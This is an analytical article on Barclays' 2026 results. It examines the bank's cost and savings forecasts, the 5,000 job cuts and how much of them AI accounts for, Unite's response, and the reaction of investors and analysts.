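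Under the 2024 plan, income of £30 billion and costs of £17 billion would have left £13 billion before bad loans and tax. Income is now set to reach £31.5 billion, but costs of £18.5 billion would leave the same £13 billion, so shareholders have gained less from the extra income than they might have hoped.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Barclays because the 2026 costs include about £300 million of structural cost actions beyond the usual amount and about £300 million for running Best Egg, which the bank had not agreed to buy when it made the plan. Without those two items, costs would be about £17.9 billion, still £0.9 billion above the target.

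Barclays can still meet its ratio target despite this overspending, as long as income stays high. Costs of £18.5 billion are 59% of £31.5 billion in income, which is within the target of the high 50s. With the £30 billion of income Barclays originally planned for, the same costs would give a ratio of 62%, no better than in 2024.

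## What £1.1 billion of savings in 2027 does to total costs

Barclays expects more than £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings in 2027, but a fall of only about £0.1 billion in total costs. It must therefore expect about £1.0 billion of additional spending, and probably nearer £1.3 billion, because one-off charges such as severance should also fall that year. If those charges return to their usual level, the cost of running the bank will rise, and total costs will fall only because Barclays is spending less on restructuring.

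### The October forecasts

| Barclays' figures of 22 October 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Structural cost actions, third quarter of 2026 | £201m |
| Structural cost actions planned for the fourth quarter | about £300m |
| Total costs in 2026 | about £18.5bn |
| Total costs in 2027 | about £18.4bn |
| Gross efficiency savings in 2027 | more than £1.1bn |

IANS's *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era* (2026) quotes the charges and cost forecasts from the bank's results document.

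The third-quarter charge for structural cost actions was more than twice the £93 million of a year earlier. Excluding these charges and the 2025 motor finance charge, pre-tax profit rose by an estimated 4.9%, from £2,405 million to £2,523 million.

Running costs rose about as quickly. Barclays reported a cost-to-income ratio of 62% for the quarter and income of £7.37 billion, so its total costs were about £4.57 billion. Subtracting the £201 million leaves about £4.37 billion, compared with £4.17 billion in the third quarter of 2025, also without motor finance. Because the bank rounds its ratio to a whole number, the increase was between 4% and 6%, while income grew by 3%. Barclays was therefore forecasting a fall in costs while its costs were growing faster than its income.

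Structural cost actions should come to about £600 million for the whole of 2026, up from £285 million in 2025. That increase accounts for around £300 million of the £750 million expected rise in total costs in 2026. It also raises the 2026 total against which 2027 costs will be compared.

### From £18.5 billion to £18.4 billion

In the simplest calculation, which ignores one-off charges, savings of £1.1 billion would reduce Barclays' total costs from £18.5 billion in 2026 to £17.4 billion in 2027. Barclays forecasts £18.4 billion, so it must be planning to add £1.0 billion of other costs. The savings equal 5.9% of the 2026 total, but Barclays expects costs to fall by only 0.5%.

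These figures are approximate. If Barclays has rounded both cost forecasts to the nearest £0.1 billion, the actual fall in costs could be from almost nothing to almost £0.2 billion. The added spending would then be between £0.9 billion and £1.1 billion, or higher if savings are well above £1.1 billion.

One-off charges affect total costs more than rounding does. The £18.5 billion includes £600 million of structural cost actions, so spending less on them in 2027 would lower total costs without any efficiency saving. The table shows three possibilities.

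| £bn | Charges stay at £0.6bn | Charges return to £0.3bn | No charges in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs in 2026 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Gross efficiency savings | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Change in structural cost actions | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Added spending | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| **Total costs in 2027** | **18.4** | **18.4** | **18.4** |
| Costs without these charges, 2026 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
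| Costs without these charges, 2027 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 |

The middle column is the most likely, because its £0.3 billion of charges is about what Barclays takes in an ordinary year. The bank presented the extra charges of late 2026 as a use for unusually high first-half profits, so they don't imply similar charges in 2027. A year with no charges is also unlikely, because Barclays has taken them every year since 2023.

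In that middle case, costs excluding structural cost actions rise from £17.9 billion to £18.1 billion. They would stay level only if Barclays took about £500 million of charges for these actions in 2027, nearly as much as in 2026. So unless it restructures heavily for a second year, the forecast fall in total costs comes entirely from a drop in these charges.

This assumes that Barclays does not count a drop in severance as an efficiency saving. It did not in its 2024 plan, which removed the 2023 charge of £927 million from the starting figure before subtracting any savings. If Barclays has changed its method, the added spending is closer to £1.0 billion and the efficiency savings are smaller than they appear.

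New spending in 2027 would be about the same as in 2026. Excluding structural cost actions and the motor finance charge, Barclays' costs were £17.2 billion in 2025 and should be about £17.9 billion in 2026. Adding the year's savings of about £0.7 billion to that increase gives roughly £1.4 billion of new spending in 2026, including about £0.3 billion to run Best Egg, the American lender. The comparable figure for 2027 is £1.3 billion. Barclays therefore does not appear to be planning to spend much more cautiously, and the main change is the larger savings it expects.

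If Barclays saved only £0.7 billion again in 2027 and everything else went as forecast, total costs would rise by £0.3 billion to £18.8 billion. With the additional £0.4 billion of savings, they would instead fall by £0.1 billion, which is a real benefit but much less striking than the headline figure suggests.

### Inflation, investment and growth

Barclays (2024) said on its half-year call that its savings were meant to create capacity "to invest in the higher returning businesses". In its 2024 plan, the bank said inflation, investment and business growth would push its costs up.

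Barclays' 2024 plan gives a rough idea of how much of the £1.3 billion might be inflation. The plan allowed £1.2 billion for inflation over three years on costs of £16.0 billion, or about 2.5% a year. The same rate on £17.9 billion is about £450 million.

Barclays said in February 2026 that investment would raise annual costs by about £800 million by 2028. Best Egg accounts for £300 million of that and is already in the 2026 figures. Much of the remaining £500 million should arrive by 2027, when Barclays plans to have doubled its annual investment, excluding acquisitions. If all of it arrived in 2027, inflation and investment together would take up £950 million, leaving about £350 million for growth.

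| Possible use of the added spending in 2027 | £m |
|---|---|
| Inflation at 2.5% | 450 |
| Investment, at most | 500 |
| Business growth, at least | 350 |
| **Total** | **1,300** |

This split is an estimate, and investment and growth overlap. A new lending system, for example, could reasonably count as either. It is more useful to separate spending that Barclays can avoid from spending that it cannot. Inflation in wages, rents and software contracts is largely outside its control and would use up about two-fifths of the £1.1 billion. Barclays has more choice over the rest, and shareholders have more reason to ask what they will get for it.

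If Barclays kept the whole £1.1 billion and paid 21% tax on it, its return on tangible equity (RoTE) would be about 1.5 percentage points higher. A £0.1 billion fall in total costs would add less than 0.2 points. These estimates use average tangible equity of about £56 billion, the figure implied by the third quarter's RoTE of 11.7% and profit for ordinary shareholders of about £1.65 billion.

That comparison is a little harsh, since some of the £1.1 billion has to cover unavoidable inflation. Without savings or higher income to offset it, inflation would reduce RoTE by about 0.6 points. Investment may also raise returns later. In July Venkatakrishnan said the plans for further cost actions made the bank more confident of a RoTE above 14% in 2028. But reducing total costs by £0.1 billion contributes very little to that target, so nearly all the improvement has to come from higher income while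 costs stay roughly level.

Costs could also exceed £18.4 billion if a very good year for trading raised bankers' bonuses. To judge whether the efficiency programme is working, an investor would need to separate the effect of higher bonuses from the savings.

### How £1.1 billion compares with other years

Barclays' February figures put savings at £1.0 billion in 2024 and £0.7 billion in 2025. EconoTimes reported that the bank had delivered "about £700 million in annual gross savings over the previous two years", which could be read as £700 million for the two years together. That reading would contradict Barclays' figures and make £1.1 billion in one year a huge increase.

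The phrase fits 2025 and 2026, the two years before 2027, if it means £700 million in each year. Barclays saved £350 million in the first half of 2026 and would reach £700 million by saving the same amount in the second. The phrase also can't mean £700 million in each of 2024 and 2025, because savings averaged £850 million over those years. Cross was most likely comparing 2027 with the usual annual rate, although "delivered" was premature for 2026, which had more than two months left.

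| Year | Gross efficiency savings |
|---|---|
| 2024 | £1.0bn |
| 2025 | £0.7bn |
| 2026 | about £0.7bn expected |
| 2027 | more than £1.1bn expected |

The 2026 figure might be higher. In 2024 Barclays made only £0.4 billion of its £1.0 billion of savings in the first half, and a similar pattern in 2026 would bring that year's total to nearly £0.9 billion. Either way, 2027 would be the bank's best year for savings since the programme began, though only slightly ahead of 2024.

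Savings of £1.1 billion in 2027 would also make up most of the bank's current target. Norman noted on the day of the results that Barclays aims to save over £2 billion from 2026 to 2028, and £1.1 billion is 55% of £2 billion. With £0.7 billion from 2026, the bank would have saved £1.8 billion by the end of 2027 and would need only about £0.2 billion more in 2028.

In February, Cross expected the savings to arrive fairly evenly, at a little under £0.7 billion a year. If Barclays still saves that much in 2028, the three-year total will be about £2.5 billion, well above the target. If it only meets the target, it will just have made some of the 2028 savings earlier. The October figures are consistent with both outcomes. Earlier savings help profit in 2027 either way, but costs in 2028 will be lower than the bank had planned only if it makes additional savings.

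The July announcement already implied savings of about this size. Adding the £500 million of savings expected from the second-half charges to the usual annual rate of savings gives a little under £1.2 billion. That probably counts some savings twice, because Barclays takes some of these charges every year, so the usual rate already includes their benefits. Counting only the savings from the £300 million of charges above the usual level gives a total of about £1.0 billion. The October figure lies between the two, so it mostly quantified a plan that investors already knew about.

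Much of the jump comes from timing. If an employee who costs Barclays £80,000 a year leaves at the end of September 2026, the bank saves £20,000 in 2026, for the last three months of the year. In 2027 it saves the full £80,000, which is £60,000 more. Most of the 2026 job cuts fall in the second half of the year, so most of the savings from them first appear in 2027.

*Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) attributes all the savings to the 2026 restructuring programme, which is probably too much. EconoTimes gives £1.1 billion as the figure for the whole bank, and Barclays has other sources of savings, such as finishing its absorption of Tesco Bank. The charges in the second half of 2026 should account for about £500 million, less than half the total.

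### Whether the savings are "a year"

Mawson also converts the £1.1 billion to 24.3 billion South African rand, which appears in the article's summary as "over R24 billion". The rate is about 22.1 rand to the pound, the same as for the bank's income (£7.4 billion, or R163.7 billion) and pre-tax profit (£2.3 billion, or R50.9 billion). The rand figure therefore adds no information about the savings, and Mawson correctly gives it for 2027 alone.

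A press figure of 12,323 crore rupees "a year" may also come from the £1.1 billion. A crore is 10 million, so the figure is 123.23 billion rupees, or £1.1 billion at 112 rupees to the pound. At 120 rupees to the pound it would be £1.03 billion, so the match depends on the exchange rate used.

The words "a year" are a bigger problem than the exchange rate, because Cross gave a figure for 2027 and did not promise another £1.1 billion in each later year. Each annual figure counts only that year's new savings, which Barclays adds to those of earlier years.

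"A year" is partly right, because most of the £1.1 billion of savings should last. If Barclays closes an office in 2027 and saves £1 million in rent, it will not pay that rent in 2028 either, so its costs in 2028 should be lower than they would otherwise have been. But to reduce costs further in 2028, Barclays would have to make new savings, such as by closing another office.

### The cost-to-income ratio and the original plan

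People kept citing the £17 billion cost figure from Barclays' original plan for 2026 long after the bank had stopped presenting it as a separate target. *Barclays Q3 Earnings Dip Y/Y as Costs, Credit Impairment Charges Rise*, an article on the third-quarter 2025 results, still listed it among the bank's projections for 2026.

| 2026 | Original plan | Latest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | £30bn | £31.5bn |
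| Total costs | £17bn | £18.5bn |
| Cost-to-income ratio | 56.7% | 58.7% |

Both ratios are in the "high 50s", but the one Barclays now expects is two percentage points higher than it first planned. To match the original ratio on £31.5 billion of income, Barclays would have to keep costs to about £17.9 billion, some £650 million less than it now expects to spend. The extra £300 million of structural cost actions accounts for nearly half of that gap. Without that £300 million, the ratio would be 57.8%.

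The comparison depends on income reaching £31.5 billion, the figure Barclays set in July. According to the headline of *Barclays Q3 Results Rise, To Buy Back £500 Mln Shares*, the bank confirmed its 2026 and 2028 targets in October. IANS reported Venkatakrishnan as saying that Barclays had achieved, or was on track to achieve, "all of our 2026 Group targets". His statement covers the targets together, so it is good evidence that the £31.5 billion figure still stood, but weaker evidence than if he had repeated the number.

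With costs of £18.5 billion, the ratio would reach 60% only if income fell to about £30.8 billion, nearly £700 million below the forecast. Third-quarter income was £250 million lower than analysts had expected, and a second miss of that size would not by itself endanger Barclays' ratio target for 2026.

The 2028 target, a cost-to-income ratio in the low 50s, is harder to meet. If income stayed at £31.5 billion in 2027, the forecast fall in costs would improve the ratio only from 58.7% to 58.4%. If income grew by 5% instead, the ratio would fall to 55.6%.

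Barclays' growth target implies income of at least £33.7 billion in 2028. If costs were still £18.4 billion, the cost-to-income ratio would be about 55%, which is hard to describe as low 50s. To reach 53%, the bank would need either £34.7 billion of income, or growth of about 5% in both 2027 and 2028, or a further net cost cut of about £0.5 billion. That cut would be five times the one it forecasts for 2027, and the bank may have fewer savings left to make by 2028.

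## The 5,000 job cuts and the part played by AI

Cutting 5,000 jobs in 2026 will probably give Barclays about a third of the £1.1 billion it expects to save in 2027. The cuts could account for the whole sum only if each job cost £220,000 a year, roughly twice the likely cost of an average Barclays employee. AI accounts for some of the cuts, most clearly among software developers. But Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, and its executives give several other reasons for the new round.

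### Number and timing

Barclays had cut about 1,000 jobs by the end of June and expected to cut another 4,000 by the end of December, according to DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026). That is about 170 jobs a month in the first half of the year and 670 a month in the second. The total is 5.4% of the 93,000 people Barclays employed at the end of 2025, which the bank rounds to 5%.

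Barclays had probably decided on many of the 4,000 job cuts before it announced them. A bank usually books severance once it has committed to the cuts, and in the third quarter Barclays booked £201 million of the roughly £500 million of structural cost actions planned for the second half. If each post cost the same to close in both quarters, the third-quarter charge covered about 1,600 of the 4,000 cuts.

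It is less clear whether Barclays will have 5,000 fewer staff at the end of the year. EconoTimes reported that the bank expected "to reduce its full-time workforce by about 5,000". This sounds like a net fall in full-time equivalents (FTE), a headcount measure in which part-time posts count as fractions. Most other reports say Barclays is eliminating 5,000 posts, which would be a gross figure. If the bank also created 2,000 posts, for example, the net fall would be 3,000.

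Some evidence suggests that the 5,000 job cuts are a gross figure, which doesn't subtract new hires. Barclays is spending more on growth and investment, some of which normally means hiring. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026), a Newsweek article, quotes a spokesperson on "building the workforce and skills needed" for the bank's strategy. The bank's headcount at the end of 2026 should show whether the figure is gross or net. A net cut would leave about 88,000 people, plus any who joined with Best Egg, the American lender. A headcount well above that would mean Barclays had hired many people while it was cutting jobs.

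Press reports also don't separate redundancies from posts that Barclays leaves empty when someone resigns. If 8% of its staff resigned or retired in a year, that would be about 7,400 people, more than the planned reduction. But they would not all leave posts that Barclays wants to close. Leaving a post empty also requires no severance pay, so a bank that relied mainly on resignations would have little reason to double its usual restructuring charges. Redundancies therefore probably make up a large part of the 5,000.

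The split between redundancies and cancelled vacancies also affects the savings. Barclays stops paying a salary when it makes someone redundant, but its spending doesn't fall when it cancels a vacancy that has been empty for a year. It does avoid a future salary, and might count that as a gross saving.

### What the 60% refers to

Support functions, which include technology, operations and finance, serve the rest of the bank without dealing with its customers. Reports agree that these functions account for about 60%, but differ on what the 60% is a share of.

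Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026) says that support functions account for 60% of the roles affected. DIGIT, Cameron and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026) also apply the figure to the job cuts. But Mawson, who quotes from Anna Cross's speech on the results call, reports that about 60% of the bank's restructuring *actions* relate to support functions. EconoTimes warns that the figure was not stated as a share of the job cuts. Mawson's account is more reliable because it follows the speech closely.

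It is therefore wrong to report that 3,000 support jobs are going, though the true number may not be far off. The answer depends on how Barclays measures its actions. Suppose the 60% is a share of the cost of closing posts:

| Cost of closing a support post, compared with other posts | Support posts among the 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 3,750 |
| The same | 3,000 |
| Half as much again | 2,500 |

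Closing support posts could cost less if many are in lower-wage countries, or more if most are senior technology jobs in London. The actions may also include office closures and other measures that don't cut jobs.

Cameron's article makes a second error. It reports the cuts in support functions as "meaning" fewer developers, but Cross said "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", which makes developers one group among several. Replacing "including" with "meaning" implies that every support job Barclays cuts is a programming job, and this makes AI seem responsible for most of the 5,000.

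### Where the jobs are

Cameron reports that Barclays told Newsweek the cuts would be worldwide, and that its executives said its UK arm would feel them most. "UK arm" could mean the bank's business in the country or Barclays UK, the division that serves households and small businesses. The division seems more likely, because Cross's examples came from call centres and branches. If so, the people affected may not all work in Britain, since a bank's technology and operations staff often serve a division from another country.

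Scotland-based DIGIT noted that Barclays had not broken the cuts down by region, so staff at the bank's large Glasgow campus did not know how many of them would lose their jobs.

*Barclays fires 5,000 people after reporting record profits (£1.6 billion)* (Williams, 2026) gives a more detailed account. It says the cuts are mainly in British retail banking and in back-office and administrative work, with a significant effect on the bank's offices in India and some job losses in the investment bank. This is plausible, but Williams gives no source, and the headline is unreliable. Barclays' profit for ordinary shareholders averaged about £2.1 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, so £1.6 billion was not a record even for that year.

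In November, Bloomberg reported that Barclays might cut about 200 jobs in its Investment Bank, some of them in New York and London, starting as early as 17 November. Barclays had not confirmed this, according to EconoTimes' *Barclays’ Cost Plan Targets 5,000 Jobs; Bloomberg Reports 200 Investment Bank Cuts* (2026). If those jobs are among the 5,000, they are only 4% of the total, which suggests that most of the cuts are falling elsewhere, even though the Investment Bank earns over two-fifths of the group's income.

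### How much of the £1.1 billion the jobs can supply

The £1.1 billion of savings works out at £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs. Barclays' operating costs in 2025 were £17,040 million, or about £183,000 for each of its 93,000 staff. These costs cover all the bank's operations, including buildings, computers, marketing and bonuses. Even if each job cut removed an average share of them, the cuts would save only about £920 million.

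Pay alone is much less. If salaries, bonuses and benefits make up between half and two-thirds of operating costs, they average between £92,000 and £122,000 per employee a year. But a few thousand highly paid bankers and traders raise that average, and the cuts fall mostly on other people. Someone in a British call centre or an Indian support office would cost far less than £92,000, while an experienced developer in London could cost more.

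The restructuring charges provide a rough check. Barclays expected its second-half charges to pay for themselves within 12 months, so £500 million of charges should save about £500 million a year. If all of that came from the 4,000 posts cut in the same period, each would save £125,000. This is slightly more than the top estimate for an average employee, and the employees leaving probably cost less than average. The charges must therefore also cover other measures, such as leaving offices, and £125,000 is best treated as an upper limit.

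Timing further reduces how much the job cuts add to savings in 2027, because people who leave during 2026 save the bank some money that year. Suppose the first 1,000 left at an even pace between January and June, and the other 4,000 between July and December. The first group would leave at the end of March on average, so Barclays would save nine months of their pay in 2026 and twelve in 2027, an increase of three months. For the second group, the saving would rise from three months of pay to twelve, an increase of nine. Together, the two groups would add as much to the 2027 savings as 3,250 people leaving on 1 January 2027.

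| Average annual cost of a post | Saving from 5,000 posts in a full year | New saving in 2027 | Share of the £1.1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | £300m | £195m | 18% |
| £80,000 | £400m | £260m | 24% |
| £100,000 | £500m | £325m | 30% |
| £120,000 | £600m | £390m | 35% |
| £220,000 | £1,100m | £715m | 65% |

The last row shows that even at £220,000 a post, the cuts would not save the full £1.1 billion in 2027, because some of the saving would come in 2026.

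The job cuts would account for a larger share of the £1.1 billion if people left later in the year. If all 4,000 people in the second group left on 31 December, the new saving in 2027 would equal a year's pay for 4,250 people. That is £340 million, or 31% of the total, at £80,000 each, and £510 million, or 46%, at £120,000 each. The most likely range is about £250 million to £450 million, and its midpoint is roughly a third of the total. The cuts could provide close to half only if the jobs are fairly expensive and most people leave late in the year.

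The other £650 million to £850 million has to come from elsewhere. Absorbing Tesco Bank will save some, but Barclays expected only about £200 million from it over three years, so it is unlikely to save much more than £100 million in 2027. Closing branches and offices, retiring old software and paying suppliers less could save more. Barclays may also cut jobs beyond the 5,000 during 2027, which would add to that year's savings.

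The £1.1 billion forecast is still plausible. In 2025 Barclays saved £700 million with less than half the restructuring charges of 2026, so it can make much of its usual savings without a large round of redundancies. If it repeats most of those savings and adds a few hundred million pounds from the 2026 job cuts, it will reach its forecast.

### The technology programme

Venkatakrishnan attributed the cuts to several years' work on the bank's technology. According to EconoTimes, Barclays is standardising its data, upgrading its infrastructure and aligning its processes, and AI is one part of that work. Cameron quotes Venkatakrishnan on the bank's "deep investments" in modernising and "harmonizing our systems".

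A large bank accumulates systems over decades, often by buying other banks, and they are seldom compatible. One may store a customer's address in a single field and another in five. One part of the bank may approve a loan in three steps while another takes seven for the same kind of loan. Employees have to copy figures between systems, check that records match and correct them when they don't. If Barclays keeps the data in one standard form, much of that work disappears, even without AI.

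Newer infrastructure saves money in another way. An old system needs people who know how to maintain it, and a bank that runs two systems for the same task pays for both. Once it moves everything to one, it can switch off the other and may need fewer maintenance staff. Aligning processes may also reduce the number of operations staff needed, because one team can do work that used to require several teams with different rules.

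Barclays is also simplifying its organisation. 凤凰网 reports that Cross told analysts the restructuring in the third and fourth quarters was sizeable and reflected both a leaner structure and the effects of AI. The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026) gives the same two causes. Removing a layer of managers saves salaries directly and doesn't require new technology.

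Cross said better customer-facing technology had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and changes to branch staffing had reduced the number of employees per branch by about 10%. She added that technology inside the call centres had made their staff more productive.

These effects multiply. If customers call 10% less often, a call centre with 1,000 staff needs 900 to answer them as quickly as before. If each person can also handle 5% more calls, it needs about 857. The 5% is an illustration, since Mawson's account of the speech gives no figure for call-centre productivity.

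Neither 10% figure measures the effect of AI. Customers might call less because an AI assistant answers their questions, or because the bank's app now lets them replace a lost card. The branch figure mostly describes how Barclays allocates its staff. It leaves out any branches the bank closed during the year, so the total number of branch employees may have fallen by more than 10%.

### AI and the developers

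Barclays reorganised how it managed its AI work about a year before the cuts. In September 2025 it promoted Antoinette O'Neill, then chief operating officer of the Investment Bank, to group chief information officer, with responsibility for areas including AI strategy. Bloomberg's *Barclays Shifts Top Investment Bank Executive to Lead AI Push* (2025) reported this from an internal memo and linked the appointment to the £2 billion of savings that Barclays was seeking by 2026. The bank's AI strategy therefore had some connection with its cost targets from the start, although a chief information officer is also responsible for keeping the bank's systems running.

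Cross's remark about developers is the strongest evidence that AI is replacing jobs at Barclays. Cross, the executive responsible for the bank's finances, gave both the kind of job and the reason in a prepared speech to investors. The claim is also plausible, because AI tools can write, test and explain computer code. Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Newsweek that specialist work such as software development was "also being increasingly automated".

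Cross's claim about productivity still lacks a measurement. Testing it would require figures for how much software Barclays' developers produced before and after they had the tools, how many faults it contained and how many developers the bank employed at each point. Counting lines of code would not be enough, since AI can produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

Higher productivity also doesn't automatically mean fewer developers. If each one produces 20% more, the bank can get the same amount of software from 17% fewer people, but it needs as many as before if it wants 20% more software. Barclays planned to double its annual investment by 2027, excluding acquisitions, and a good part of that presumably involves software. If the bank needs fewer developers while its plans grow, either their productivity is rising faster than its demand for software or it is getting more of its software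 from outside suppliers. In the second case, it would still have to pay for the work.

Gross efficiency savings also leave out new spending, such as the cost of AI tools. Suppose Barclays cuts a developer's post that costs £100,000 a year and spends £20,000 more on AI tools for the remaining team. It can report a gross saving of £100,000, though its costs have fallen by only £80,000. The more its savings depend on AI, the more the gross figure overstates the benefit, unless the bank deducts the cost of the tools first.

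If 3,000 of the 5,000 jobs are in support functions, a third of those are developers' jobs, and Barclays would have kept all the developers without AI, then AI would account for 1,000 of the cuts, or 20%. If two-thirds of the support jobs were developers' jobs, AI would account for 2,000, or 40%. At £100,000 a job, these cuts would save £100 million to £200 million in a full year, or between 9% and 18% of the £1.1 billion.

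These shares could be too low, because AI may also have reduced the work in call centres, finance and compliance. They could equally be too high, because some of the developers probably maintained old systems that Barclays has now switched off, and it would have cut those posts anyway.

### Icing or cake

Venkatakrishnan described AI's role more modestly than the headlines did. He said Barclays would use AI widely, but called it "the icing on the cake, not the cake", as quoted by Mawson. Business Standard called the programme an "AI-led cost drive", and Euronews made the same connection in its headline, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026).

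The two executives' statements are compatible. Cross said that AI had reduced the need for one type of employee, while Venkatakrishnan was describing the whole programme. Both statements are true if AI has removed several hundred developer posts, and simpler systems, fewer managers and changes in branches have removed most of the rest. They fit less well if AI accounts for most of the 5,000 cuts.

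His metaphor also implies an order for the work. Barclays had to standardise the data first, because an AI system is of little use for answering questions about a customer if the bank holds four conflicting records for that customer. On this view, AI contributes little by itself but may contribute more once the rest of the work is finished, so it could account for a larger share of any later job cuts.

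Executives have reasons to overstate or understate AI's part in job cuts. Crediting AI makes redundancies sound like progress and tends to please investors. Playing it down makes the bank look less eager to replace people with machines and justifies the money Barclays has spent on its older systems. Venkatakrishnan's remark is therefore not a neutral estimate, but it carries some weight because it goes against the more fashionable explanation.

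The timing of the cuts supports him. Barclays is cutting so many jobs in the second half of 2026 because an unusually profitable first half gave it money to spend on severance. AI may have influenced which jobs it chose to cut.

Maple similarly told Newsweek that the announcement was a sign that investment in AI was "beginning to influence employment decisions in banking". But Maple thought it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, given the bank's wider programme to cut costs and modernise.

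Surveys of other companies give some reason for caution about attributing job cuts to AI. Mawson cites research by the consultancy McKinsey in which 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds said AI had made little or no difference to total employment. Even so, 39% expected reductions in the year ahead, up from 32% a year earlier.

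American figures seem to point the other way. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job-cut announcements, counted 573,195 planned cuts in the first nine months of 2026. Employers cited AI for 120,136 of them, or 21%, more than for any other reason. In September alone, the share was 9%. But the firm records the reasons employers give, so its count, like a headline about Barclays, doesn't show whether AI has replaced a job or the company would have cut it anyway.

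### The 5,000 jobs cut in 2023

Barclays cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 as well, Fortune (2024) reported. The two rounds are alike in more than size.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Structural cost actions | £927m in the fourth quarter, much of it write-downs | About £600m over the year |
| Reasons given | Fewer management layers, better technology and automation | Simpler organisation, better technology, AI |
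| Jobs affected | Included British back-office jobs, among them IT | Included support functions, among them developers |

In November 2023 Barclays cut 900 jobs in Britain, according to the trade union Unite. The jobs were in compliance, finance, legal, policy, IT and risk. The Irish News (2023) quoted the bank as saying that it was cutting staff "as management layers are reduced" and as it improved its technology and automation. Barclays could have given the same explanation in October 2026, with the addition of AI.

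A cut of this size is not in itself evidence that AI has changed the bank, because Barclays has cut 5,000 jobs before without mentioning AI in its public explanation. But companies usually start with the jobs that are easiest to cut, and by 2026 Barclays had already removed many of those. AI may have allowed it to make a second round of cuts that would otherwise have damaged its service. If so, AI matters more than the similar size of the two cuts suggests.

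The earlier round also shows that pairing a number of job cuts with a savings target can mislead. *Barclays Bank is reportedly axing up to 2,000 jobs* (Prakash, 2023) described a plan to cut up to $1.25 billion of costs that included up to 2,000 jobs. Dividing one by the other gives $625,000 a job, which is even less believable than £220,000, because the job cuts were only one part of the plan, as they are now.

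Barclays' costs rose over the two years after the 2023 job cuts. It still had about 93,000 staff at the end of 2025, partly because Tesco Bank had added to the total.

### The union's response

Unite represents about 35,000 Barclays workers in Britain. They work in branches, corporate functions and operational roles, which are many of the areas where the bank is cutting jobs. The union's general secretary, Sharon Graham, accused Barclays of using AI as an "excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce" and of taking a "short-term, kneejerk approach". She said employers should train their employees so that they could stay in work as technology changed. Unite described its talks with the bank as urgent and frank, according to 凤凰网.

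Cameron notes that critics of Barclays have used Venkatakrishnan's cake remark against the bank. The remark helps Unite's case, because if AI is only the icing, most of the people losing their jobs are losing them for other reasons. But the word "excuse" is a little unfair to Cross and Venkatakrishnan, who did not blame AI for all 5,000 cuts, though newspaper headlines came closer to doing so.

The word "kneejerk" also doesn't fit well with a programme that began in 2023. Unite could more fairly object to the speed of the final stage, in which 4,000 posts are due to go in six months.

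Barclays replied to the point about skills by telling Newsweek that it was investing £150 million in "our colleagues' future skills by 2030". Spread across 93,000 people, that is about £1,600 each, or £400 a year over four years. The bank plans to spend four times the £150 million on structural cost actions in 2026 alone. The investment is small as a response to the union's complaint, though Barclays may well have other training budgets.

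Retraining cannot save every job. If Barclays no longer needs a department that reconciles two sets of records, teaching its staff to do that work better will not help them. They would need to move to another part of the bank, which depends on where Barclays is hiring. Barclays expects to add over £1 billion of other spending in 2027, some of it on growing businesses that will need staff, so Unite can reasonably argue that existing employees should be offered those jobs first. A branch employee could probably move into another customer-service job with modest training. Moving a back-office worker from India to a growing lending business in the United States would be far less practical.

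## How investors and analysts responded

Barclays shares closed 2.3% lower on 22 October 2026, while the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, fell 0.3%. The drop in Barclays shares is poor evidence of what investors thought of the job cuts. Weak bond trading is enough to explain it, and the small fall in total costs that Barclays forecasts for 2027 would justify a change of only about 1% in the share price. Several analysts kept their positive ratings, though JPMorgan lowered its price target.

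### Expectations before the results

Two days before the October results, Norman wrote that Barclays' Investment Bank could be in line for another big boost. Its income had risen by 11% to £8 billion in the first half of 2026, he noted, and its equities income had grown by 45% to £1.3 billion in the second quarter. He also expected investors to look for progress in making Barclays less dependent on the division, which is hard to show in a quarter when its traders do very well.

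Investors got little of either. The division's growth slowed from 11% to 1%, and its share of group income fell mainly because bond trading was poor.

By 9 October the Canadian bank RBC had already cut its price target for Barclays from 550p to 525p, according to *RBC stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Outperform'* (2026). A price target is the level an analyst thinks a share should reach, usually within a year. RBC still rated the shares "outperform", meaning it expected them to do better than similar ones.

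The shares were also falling before the results. On 19 October they lost 3.5% after the Financial Times reported that the Bank of England was examining whether Barclays traders had misstated information about hard-to-sell private loans to make them look less risky. The Thai financial news site RYT9 described the day's trading in its daily London market report, *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นลอนดอน* (2026), and reported that an index of bank shares fell 2.3% that day and another 0.8% the next.

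### The share price on the day

Barclays shares were worth about 401p after the results, calculated from a 570p target that Ryder (2026), in *Barclays’ (BARC) Buy Rating Reiterated at Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft*, puts at 42.23% above the share price. If 401p was the closing price on 22 October, the shares fell about 9p that day.

The fall reduced Barclays' market value by roughly £1.3 billion. Barclays earned £1.93 billion for ordinary shareholders in the first quarter of 2026, or 14.1p a share, according to Morningstar's *Barclays announces GBP500 million buyback amid "solid" first quarter* (2026). Those figures imply about 13.7 billion shares, worth £55 billion at 401p.

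The FTSE 100 is a poor benchmark for a bank's shares on that day. It fell by about 0.5% in the morning but recovered roughly half of the loss by the close, partly because Rentokil and London Stock Exchange Group had reported good results. AstraZeneca, GSK and Unilever, which have little in common with Barclays, also rose. But the index of bank shares fell to its lowest level since June, according to RYT9.

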